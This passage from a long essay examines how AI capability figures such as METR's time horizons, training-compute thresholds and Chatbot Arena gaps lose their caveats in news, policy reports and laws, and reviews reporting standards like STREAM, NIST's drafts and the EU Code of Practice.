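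Greenberg called one of the processes amplification, in which papers with no new data repeat a claim and make it look better supported. Another was invention, which includes turning a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it. Both have close parallels here. The pages on Opus 4.6 add no measurements, but someone searching for the figure finds 14.5 hours on many sites and may take this for agreement. All of them depend on one calculation that METR has since replaced. Many later writers never cited the correction, much as happened with Greenberg's six critical papers.

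Anyone can check Opus 4.6's time horizon on METR's page in a minute, whereas readers of the medical papers had to find and weigh conflicting experiments, which takes expertise.

Figures that make AI look weak spread in the same way. The claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing came from a study associated with MIT in August 2025. *Forbes*, *Axios*, *The Hill*, *Harvard Business Review* and dozens of others repeated it, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares. Wiblin, a podcast host, examined the claim and calls it a myth. He adds that people worked hard to explain how the figure could be true, which can make a doubtful number seem established.

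### Exaggeration that starts at the source

Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often begins in press releases, before journalists write their stories. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the studies they described and with 668 news stories. They found that 40% of the press releases gave readers more direct advice than the study did, and 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect.

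News stories usually followed the press release. When the release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. For exaggerated advice, the shares were 58% and 17%. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little by exaggerating. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some topics may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate.

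The GPT-4 figure fits this pattern best, because OpenAI's own announcement included the doubtful percentile. METR and DeepSeek were more careful, and their figures belong to the smaller share of cases in which the exaggeration appears only in the coverage. That share may be larger for AI than it was for health research in 2011, because many of the pages that repeat AI figures have no reporter to check them with the source, and some seem to have no human writer.

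### Machine summaries

gentic.news labels its articles as AI-generated. On 16 February 2026 it credited METR's benchmark with a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, four days before METR published one. Other people had been estimating the model's horizon from different benchmarks, and the program may have confused one of their estimates with a measurement by METR. A human writer could make the same mistake, but would have had to overlook that METR's page did not yet list the model.

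Newsroom America's overview of the November article in *MIT Technology Review* cites two earlier summaries of that article on the same site as its sources. Information about METR's new tasks therefore passed from METR to the magazine, then to the summaries, and then to the overview. The overview keeps the central finding about judgement and the detail that none of the tests designed by AI was useful, but it omits the 50% success rate.

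Two short summaries of the magazine's February article made a larger error and described the wrong chart. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* describes METR's graph as a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve. *MIT Review Explains AI's Most Misunderstood Graph* (2026) takes it for the benchmark chart that companies publish with every new language model. Both descriptions are plausible for an AI chart, and both summaries sensibly warn against reading too much into it.

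## How figures enter policy documents and laws

Capability numbers lose part of their meaning even in official reports, which can run to hundreds of pages and usually have expert reviewers. This often happens when the main chapters are condensed into a summary. Legislators face a different problem, because a compute threshold sets an exact cutoff for an uncertain quantity.

### One result in several wordings

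The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific account of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute, including nominees from over 30 countries. METR's time horizons appear in at least five places in the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the wording differs from place to place.

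According to the list of key developments at the front of the report, AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The section on current capabilities gives the best systems' success rates as 50% on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of about 25 minutes. "Reliably" therefore means about four times in five. This is a far better use of the word than on the web pages that applied it to a 50% success rate, but someone who reads only the front of the report won't learn that one attempt in five fails.

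The chapter on the years to 2030 has the most complete caveats. Bengio and colleagues write there that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. They add that the test tasks lack features of real work, such as incomplete information and limited resources.

The section that introduces AI agents, however, states that the "complexity" of tasks doubles every seven months. METR measures how long tasks take people, not how complex they are. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its 2-minute ones.

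None of these passages gives an interval, and the growth rate was out of date almost immediately. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and METR introduced its larger task set on 29 January 2026, days before the report came out. Bengio and colleagues project the older rate forward, to tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 64 hours by the start of 2030, or eight working days. METR's January rate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives about 1,340 hours, or 34 working weeks. That rate comes from 50% horizons, and four years is a long way to extend either trend. Even so, a government would prepare differently for an AI that can do a week's work than for one that can do eight months' work.

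The next document to repeat the claim left out the success rate altogether. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a brief by the British think tank BISI on the report, states that AI systems can autonomously complete software tasks that need "multiple hours of human programmer time". That is barely true at a 50% success rate and false at 80%.

The executive summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that performance in some areas was "doubling every eight months", but performance has no unit that can double. The figure almost certainly refers to the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete, for which AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. AISI runs its own tests of this length, so it had all the details when it wrote the summary.

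AISI is much more careful in its section on those results. It gives a newer estimate of 4.7 months, along with the success rate (80%), the token limit (2.5 million), the starting date (late 2024) and the older estimate it replaced. It also warns that the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The change from 8 months to 4.7 came after only three months and raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Anyone who copied the figure from the summary would soon have been using less than half the current estimate of yearly growth.

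### Seven months in the Senate

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start the campaign to slow down AI development, and they name Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders among the campaigners. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate on 25 February, Sanders (2026) cited METR and said that the length of tasks AI can complete "is doubling roughly every 7 months".

He kept the source, the quantity that doubles and the word "roughly", which is more than many news reports kept, but he left out the success rate, the kind of task and the fact that the length is measured in human working time. METR had published its clarification of these points on 22 January, a month before the speech, according to *Notes*, its list of informal publications.

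Sanders wasn't wrong to cite a doubling time of seven months, which was still METR's own description of the trend since 2019. The newer rate, a doubling about every four months since 2023, would have supported his argument better, so leaving out which version a figure comes from doesn't always exaggerate the trend.

His next sentence began "And it is not just what AI companies are saying", which seemed to count METR as one of them. METR is independent of those companies, which was a good reason to cite it.

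Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has predicted that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. In the same speech, Sanders multiplied the two numbers and told the Senate that AI would have "100 times the impact". Hassabis's comparison was a figure of speech, and nobody has defined a unit of impact in which the multiplication would make sense.

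The senator also said that training the most advanced models would soon require "an octillion calculations", or 10^27, but then described this number of operations as an amount of data. The forecast is reasonable. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next model larger than Fable would take about 1.5 × 10^27. The senator's comparison with all the grains of sand on Earth is much less reasonable, because 10^27 grains of one cubic millimetre each would take up about three quarters of the volume of the oceans.

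The speech announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. A 24 March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) contains no figure from METR. Its findings are mostly quotations from executives and scientists, and the most exact numbers in them are personal fortunes, such as Elon Musk's $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction". The draft repeats Hassabis's prediction without the multiplication. One of its two tests for an AI data centre is a power capacity above 20 megawatts, which an inspector can check. METR's number may have helped persuade people that a law was needed, but none of the draft's rules are based on it.

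The table records what was left of the time-horizon figures in each text, next to the figure itself.

| Text | Definition | Conditions | Uncertainty | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, key developments | programming tasks, "reliably" | none | "about" | compared with a year earlier |
| Bengio and colleagues, main chapters | software tasks, 50% and 80% | differences from real work | caveats in words, no interval | evidence before December 2025 |
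| BISI | software tasks, no success rate | none | none | none |
| AISI, executive summary | "some areas" | none | none | none |
| AISI, cyber results | cyber tasks, 80% | token limit | warning in words | February 2026, with the older estimate |
| Sanders | length of tasks | none | "roughly" | none |

### A lead of 1.70%

Stanford University's AI Index 2025, an annual report that policymakers use, gives the gap between the best US and Chinese models as a percentage. The US lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These are percentage differences in ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

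The ratings work like those of chess players. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes is:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the level of the scale is arbitrary and a percentage of a rating has no fixed meaning. Suppose the best Chinese model has 1,360 points. A lead of 1.70% is then 23 points, and the US model should win 53% of the votes. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the US model would still win 53% of the votes, but its lead would fall to 1.0%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would raise the lead to 6.4%, also with no change in the votes.

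Percentage leads are also hard to compare between dates, because the best models' ratings rise over time. If the best Chinese model had about 1,150 points in January 2024, a lead of 9.26% was 106 points, enough to win 65% of the votes. On these assumed ratings, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.6 in points but 5.4 in percentages.

The second decimal place in "1.70%" is also meaningless, because it is finer than one point on a rating of 1,360, which is 0.07%. Even the 11 points that the site's operators thought a developer could gain from private testing are nearly half of a 23-point lead.

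A fall from 65% to 53% is large, so the direction of the change is not in doubt. A policy writer could report the finding as a share of votes, which would remind readers that the figure measures which answers visitors to a website prefer. Debates about export controls usually concern military and economic power, and chat preferences are weak evidence of either.

### How 10^25 and 10^26 became legal lines

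The reasons for using training compute in law are well documented. As Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compute is predictable, inexpensive to calculate and open to outside checks. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small developers.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and calls for an initial threshold that regulators can adjust, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^25. The European Commission gave a practical reason in its published answers to common questions, which was that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4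 and probably Google's Gemini.

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's compute is a "speculative" estimate. European legislators therefore seem to have based an exact legal threshold partly on one of the least certain numbers in the field. This did little harm, because they only needed to know that GPT-4 was above the threshold.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in October 2023. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, share safety test results and report how they protected the models from theft. The threshold was temporary and would apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. No model had reached it when the order was issued. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed 10^26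 was Grok 3, in February 2025.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its 10^26 figure remained in use. As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes, the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used it to define "controlled models". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest models, uses it too. The stopgap figure became a standard because later drafters copied it without the word "until", which had marked it as temporary.

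### An exact line for an inexact risk

A model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's heaviest duties, and one trained with 0.99 × 10^25 normally doesn't, although nobody believes that one is noticeably more dangerous than the other. The sharp threshold lets developers tell in advance whether a duty applies, so it isn't false precision in itself. The error is to treat the threshold as a measurement of danger and assume that a model above it is dangerous or one below it is safe.

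Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, and recommend it only as a first filter. They argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safety measures the model needs. The AI Act mostly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

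The bigger problem is that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different level of capability each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Bengio and colleagues put the gain at two- to sixfold a year, with a central estimate of threefold. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in 40 months at the slow rate, 25 months at the central rate and 15 months at the fast one.

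They also write that progress at the upper end of this range would let models match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That doesn't follow from their figures. A sixfold improvement each year compounds to nearly 1,300-fold over four years, while a 10- to 100-fold gain over the same period requires only a two- or threefold improvement each year, roughly. A regulator who relied on the sentence would badly underestimate how quickly a fixed threshold could become obsolete if progress were that fast.

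Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold alone could miss quite capable models. He said that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for the models of large developers.

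McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. An argument that goes against a company's interest deserves some extra weight, although the added burden may be modest for a developer that already has to meet the EU's duties at 10^25 FLOP. He also wants rules to depend partly on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

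There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that if models just above it prove harmless, regulators should raise it and concentrate on riskier ones. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold begins to apply to smaller developers, for whom the duties are a heavier burden.

### When compute is only an estimate

Under these rules, an outsider's estimate does not by itself put a model over the threshold. The developer, who knows which chips ran and for how long, must calculate the training compute. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so a forecast from the training plan can be enough to require notification.

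Even the developer needs to know which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method. They considered the details unimportant because compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equaled only six months of growth. That is a fair argument about the trend, but a twofold error can put a model that is close to a threshold on the wrong side of it.

They also wanted to count only pretraining, since later stages usually took about 1% as much compute and, in the largest case they knew of, about 14%. The growth of reinforcement learning has since made that reasoning outdated. Biden's order added up the compute from two stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Recital 111 of the AI Act goes further and includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI's estimates exclude this, so a model could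 correctly be listed below 10^25 in its database and still be above it under the Act.

Journalists, researchers and legislators who want to know which models a rule would cover often have only outside estimates. They would do better to state the probability that a model is above the threshold than to sort models into "above" and "below". Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the estimate for a model is 3 × 10^26, and the errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a bell curve. If Epoch AI labels the estimate "Confident" (90% of such estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value), the probability that the model is above the threshold is 95%. It is 78% if the label is "Likely" (within a factor of 10) and 70% if it is "Speculative".

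Those percentages assume that estimates are too low as often as they are too high, which was apparently untrue for Claude. Nesov lowered the estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 to about 7 × 10^25, which moved them from above the American threshold to below it. Both figures are well above the European threshold, so even the first estimate was accurate enough for the EU's purposes.

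### How many models will cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models (median 165) will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 (median 81) will have exceeded 10^26. These ranges are 90% intervals. The upper end of each is about three times the lower end, which matters to an agency deciding how many evaluators to hire.

Epoch AI made a separate forecast for 10^26. Its summary gives a single path, from 10 models by 2026 to over 200 by 2030, but the rest of the report sets out three scenarios:

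| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | New models a year near the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | more than 50 | about 80 | 528 |

Each scenario also has an 80% interval, which covers uncertainty in the price of computing power, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models. It excludes uncertainty about investment and the number of models, because the scenarios differ in these. Quoting the median scenario's interval as the uncertainty of the whole forecast would therefore leave out the largest part of that uncertainty. Epoch AI gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so the range from 61 to 528 isn't a confidence interval.

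Neither forecast counts regulated models. Epoch AI includes only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and treats a model and its later versions as one if they share a pretraining run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count once, while a regulator might count them twice. The notability rule makes little difference near the frontier but excludes many models far below it. When Epoch AI made its forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them were notable.

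Both forecasts also start from estimates of past training compute. Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high, which suggests that the counts above 10^26 started too high, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, an estimate four times too high makes a developer appear to cross a threshold 11 months early. The counts above 10^25 should be less affected, since the leading models are far above that threshold.

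The increase remains steep despite these objections, because even the conservative scenario has six times as many models above 10^26 in 2030 as in 2027. Regulators could respond with a threshold that moves with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year (median forecasts). But they would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and other developers couldn't calculate in advance whether the rule applied to them.

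### A projection that kept its range

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, projects the training compute of frontier models into the 2040s. It relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis. Its central finding is that frontier models could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

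The three charts in Scharre's executive summary show training compute, compute adjusted for better algorithms, and the cost of the final training run. Each has a central line and a band from a low to a high estimate, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band is drawn on the chart, so a screenshot includes it, unlike METR's interval. In the text, Scharre gives a span of years instead of a date. Beside the cost chart, he also states an awkward assumption, that he slowed the growth in costs by an "arbitrarily" chosen amount as they approached what private companies can afford.

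Scharre's most quotable number is less secure. With better algorithms included, he puts the increase over GPT-4 at "approximately one million times", roughly 1,000 times more compute multiplied by a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. He estimates that efficiency doubles every eight to nine months. Over seven years, doubling every eight months gives a gain of about 1,450-fold, while doubling every nine months gives about 650-fold, so this difference alone changes the result more than twofold. "One million" is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude. The starting point is also uncertain, though Scharre labels it "GPT-4 estimated compute" on the chart.

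Bengio and colleagues are less careful on the same subject. In the key points of their chapter on 2030, they write that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits. A few pages later, they say it would be roughly 3,000 times today's level by then if the current trend of fivefold growth a year continued. Three years of fivefold growth give 125 and five years give 3,125, so the two figures probably start from different years. Neither figure has a range, and two officials quoting the same report could give figures that differ by a factor of about 25.

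### How often this happens

These cases can't show how often policy documents drop a number's caveats. They involve well-known numbers in prominent texts, and a number may become well known partly because someone has already removed its caveats. Several also involve the same METR result, so those cases are not independent.

The reports from AISI and from Bengio and colleagues are evidence of where the loss happens. Both include the success rate in the main text but omit it from the summary. The writers knew this qualification and had access to the source, so summarising can explain the omission, while ignorance or a long chain of copying cannot. A legislator's staff are more likely to read the summary than the chapter, and a later brief such as BISI's may also draw on the summary.

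Nobody seems to have systematically counted such losses for AI figures in policy documents. Petroc Sumner's comparison of health research, press releases and news stories would be a good model. Researchers could draw 200 capability figures at random from a defined set of government reports, hearings and bills, trace each to its source, and have two people independently record whether its definition, conditions, uncertainty and version survived. If half of the figures had lost their uncertainty, the margin of error on that share would be about 7 percentage points.

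## What evaluators and developers should publish with a number

A journalist can pass on a margin of error only if whoever produced the number published one. Several groups have therefore written rules on what developers and evaluators should publish with a number. Most of the rules are voluntary, and few people have checked whether anyone follows them, but the existing checks show fairly clearly which details are left out.

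### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

AI companies usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a report on its safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what these reports should contain about benchmarks of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 1 of the standard came out in August 2025 and seems to be the current one. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

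STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all. For example, a test that experts grade has different criteria from one that a model grades. A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For uncertainty, a developer gets half a point for a confidence interval or standard error, and the full point for also stating how many times it ran the test. Other criteria cover the number of questions, the exact model version, any change to the benchmark's usual method, and the prompts, tools and token limits.

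All of this has to be in the report itself. A developer that cites another paper for human experts' scores without repeating them loses the points. Anyone who copies a score from the report will then find its context there too.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to another. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the best result for any test was 11 of 23, and in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19.

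The developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report. On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. None of the three printed an example question, described in full how it had prompted and equipped the model, or said exactly what results would have changed its conclusions.

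The virology test also shows why a change of method matters. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's creators recommend a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no progress between the two models, though there probably was some. OpenAI did name the format it used, and the creators published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

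Reed and colleagues scored the companies' model reports against STREAM, a standard they had all helped write. They sent the companies their scores for comment before publishing. A bigger limitation is that all three reports came out before STREAM did. The comparison therefore provides a baseline, and only a repeat with newer reports could show whether the standard has changed anything.

### Guidance for outside testers

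The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent organisations that test AI models. Its launch invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, says the group would release a new standard for independent evaluations at the event. That standard, AEF-1, covers the terms on which an outsider tests a model, such as the tester's independence and access, but not statistics. These terms matter for a headline number because a careful interval is much less useful if the developer could choose which results the tester published. Organisations adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and there seems to be no public count of how many evaluations meet it.

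The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on benchmarks in early 2026. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks, and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and asks for comments by 31 March. The guide is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also invited comments from people who buy AI systems and rely on the results. A Princeton group sent findings on the reliability of AI agents, which a single average score can hide (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

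The second document, NIST AI 800-3, is the statistical report by Keller and colleagues that separates accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions. It recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both how hard each question is and how well each AI model does. This method often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual calculations when applied to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It also shows how much of the variation comes from the questions, so a tester can decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones.

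In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers tests of "uplift", or how much a system improves what people can do. Governments are also working on common practices through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. Its first guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is meant to support third-party evaluators. AISI, the British member, expects the guide to make evaluations easier to compare. There isn't much evidence of compliance yet because all of this guidance is so new.

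### Results that software can read

A program that collects scores from hundreds of reports needs the same details in the same place each time. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for this. Each test run gets a file with labelled fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results with any standard error or confidence interval. A second, optional file holds the model's answers to individual questions.

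The benefit of this format is clearest when two correct numbers differ, because it includes both and how each was produced. Testers have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different testing software. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is even easier to misread. For identical predictions, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the error is averaged over tokens and 8.79 if it is averaged over words.

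Nobody can edit a record once the collection has accepted it. Errors lead to a separate correction or retraction, so readers can still see the old figure and know that it was replaced.

By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format filled in a field and then averaged the formats:

| Field | Average share filled in |
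|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Address of the source | 96% |
| Type of score | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

These averages make reporting look more complete than it is, because a small, well-documented format counts as much as a huge, poorly documented one. When every result counts equally, 98% of results lack the name of the service that ran the model.

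*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website built on this collection. The website traces each score to an exact test. For example, it identifies "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" as accuracy on MATH-500, a particular version of the test, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows which details are missing. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and type of score, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' included none.

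That zero probably understates how much developers disclose, because a setting in a PDF footnote counts only if someone entered it in the collection. Some developers do publish such details, such as the number of trials Anthropic averaged for its SWE-bench Verified scores. But anyone who gets scores from a database won't see these details, even if the developer published them.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score reported by only one party. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise. On a 30-question test, for example, two more right answers add 6.7 points.

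Their paper also gives two sizes for its collection, 101,843 results in the summary and 101,955 in the main text. The difference is harmless, but it shows how easily even people who study the problem can mix up versions.

### What European and Californian law asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluation results. The Code requires these evaluations to be valid within the test, carry over outside it, and be reproducible. A separate form has fields for the model's training compute and the method used to obtain that figure.

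The AI Office receives the full safety report, while the developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators can ask for the compute figure, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how well the signatories comply.

The rules for outside testing are also unfinished. Under the Code, developers should give external evaluators appropriate access, but the Code doesn't define what counts as appropriate in practice. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be.

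California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the removals as far as they can. The law doesn't require developers to report a margin of error or the total training compute.

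Both the Code and SB 53 also cover risks from models that a company uses internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, offers a single format for reporting on internal use that would suit the Code and two other sets of rules. Using one format is sensible because a developer that writes a different report for each regulator is more likely to publish figures that don't match.

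These laws are about severe risks, so they don't cover most headline numbers. A developer can publish its score on a mathematics or ordinary coding test in a launch post with no details, unless it used the score in a risk assessment.

### What METR and Epoch AI already do

METR publishes its results for individual runs, its code and a dated log of changes, which made the outside reanalyses of its time horizons possible. Outsiders still can't check whether METR gave its harder tasks to faster professionals, because the individual human times aren't public. METR could make this check possible by publishing the time for each attempt with an anonymous ID for the contractor.

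METR also refuses to highlight exact values above 16 hours for its older set of tasks, but its data file still exposed a more exact figure for Claude Mythos Preview. A program that reads the file won't pick up a caveat that appears only in prose. The file needs a separate field that marks a value as "at least", or it should omit values above the limit.

Epoch AI records a method and a confidence label for each of its compute estimates and publishes intervals with its capabilities index. It also keeps the old and new versions of FrontierMath on separate pages and marks the old one as old, so a reader who finds a 2025 score can see that it belongs to a different test. These practices seem to take little work compared with running the tests, and no law requires them.

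### Whether the rules would have caught three errors

The score of just over 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 on FrontierMath is the best example of why developers should follow a checklist such as STREAM. STREAM covers whether the developer tested the version it released, what tools and limits it used, and how many of the test's questions it included. These details would have explained much of the difference between OpenAI's score and the 10% that Epoch AI measured later. A confidence interval would not have explained it, because the two tests used different models. STREAM also covers the developer's role in creating the benchmark, so following it would have disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

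STREAM doesn't apply to mathematics, though, and timing would have been a problem even if it did. OpenAI reported the score four months before it released o3, so it could have said at most that the score came from a preview model with a large computing budget. Readers also needed a new score on release day, next to the old one.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, was wrong because of a badly chosen penalty in the calculation. No form would have prevented this, since METR could have filled in every field truthfully and still published the wrong figure. Open code gives other people a chance to find such a fault, and a dated log lets readers see the correction.

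The log didn't help people who never went back to METR's page. With a shared format, a website that displays the 14.5 hours could automatically check whether a newer record had replaced it, but only if people filled in the necessary fields. Reuel and colleagues include a field for whether a model or benchmark is current or out of date, but no record in their collection used it.

The error about Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from an outsider, Ethan Mollick, who claimed that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had published no figure he could check this against. Neither STREAM nor SB 53 calls for a public total. The EU's form includes one, but it is for regulators, and the Code didn't exist when the model launched in February 2025. Anthropic could have prevented the mistake by writing "below 10^26 operations" in the launch report and noting which stages of training that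 included.

### Objections and replies

McCaslin and colleagues say a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template. This matters because developers write their reports in a hurry, and a long form takes time away from testing. Calculating a margin of error with the simple formula costs nothing, but repeated runs cost money, particularly for agents that work for hours. If developers leave out the settings, though, others have to pay to repeat the runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the expensive agent tests.

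Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted documentation that evaluators must fill in by hand. The better solution is for testing software to save the settings automatically and for evaluators to write only a few items themselves.

Some details are trade secrets, such as the prompts and tools a developer may have spent months on to get the best results from its model. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that the work was sound. The public must trust that party, so its independence matters. For training compute, a developer can publish an upper or lower limit. A competitor would learn very little from "below 10^26", but that limit would have been enough for Mollick.

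Publishing test questions risks contamination, and questions on dangerous subjects can also help people who intend harm. STREAM calls for only one example question, with the sensitive parts removed if necessary. Testers can also list by number the questions each model got right, without publishing the questions themselves. That list is enough for a paired comparison of two models. If even one leak would matter, a third party can hold the test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that runs models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis.

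I find the objection about false rigour the hardest to answer.

A narrow interval can make a weak test look scientific, as STREAM's own model answer shows. It describes an imaginary system that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs would produce almost exactly that interval by itself, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from which questions happen to be in the test. The example implies a test of about 33 questions, because seven more right answers raise the score by 21.5 points. If the questions' difficulties were evenly spread, an interval that allowed for other, similar questions would extend about 11 points in each direction, making it twice as wide.

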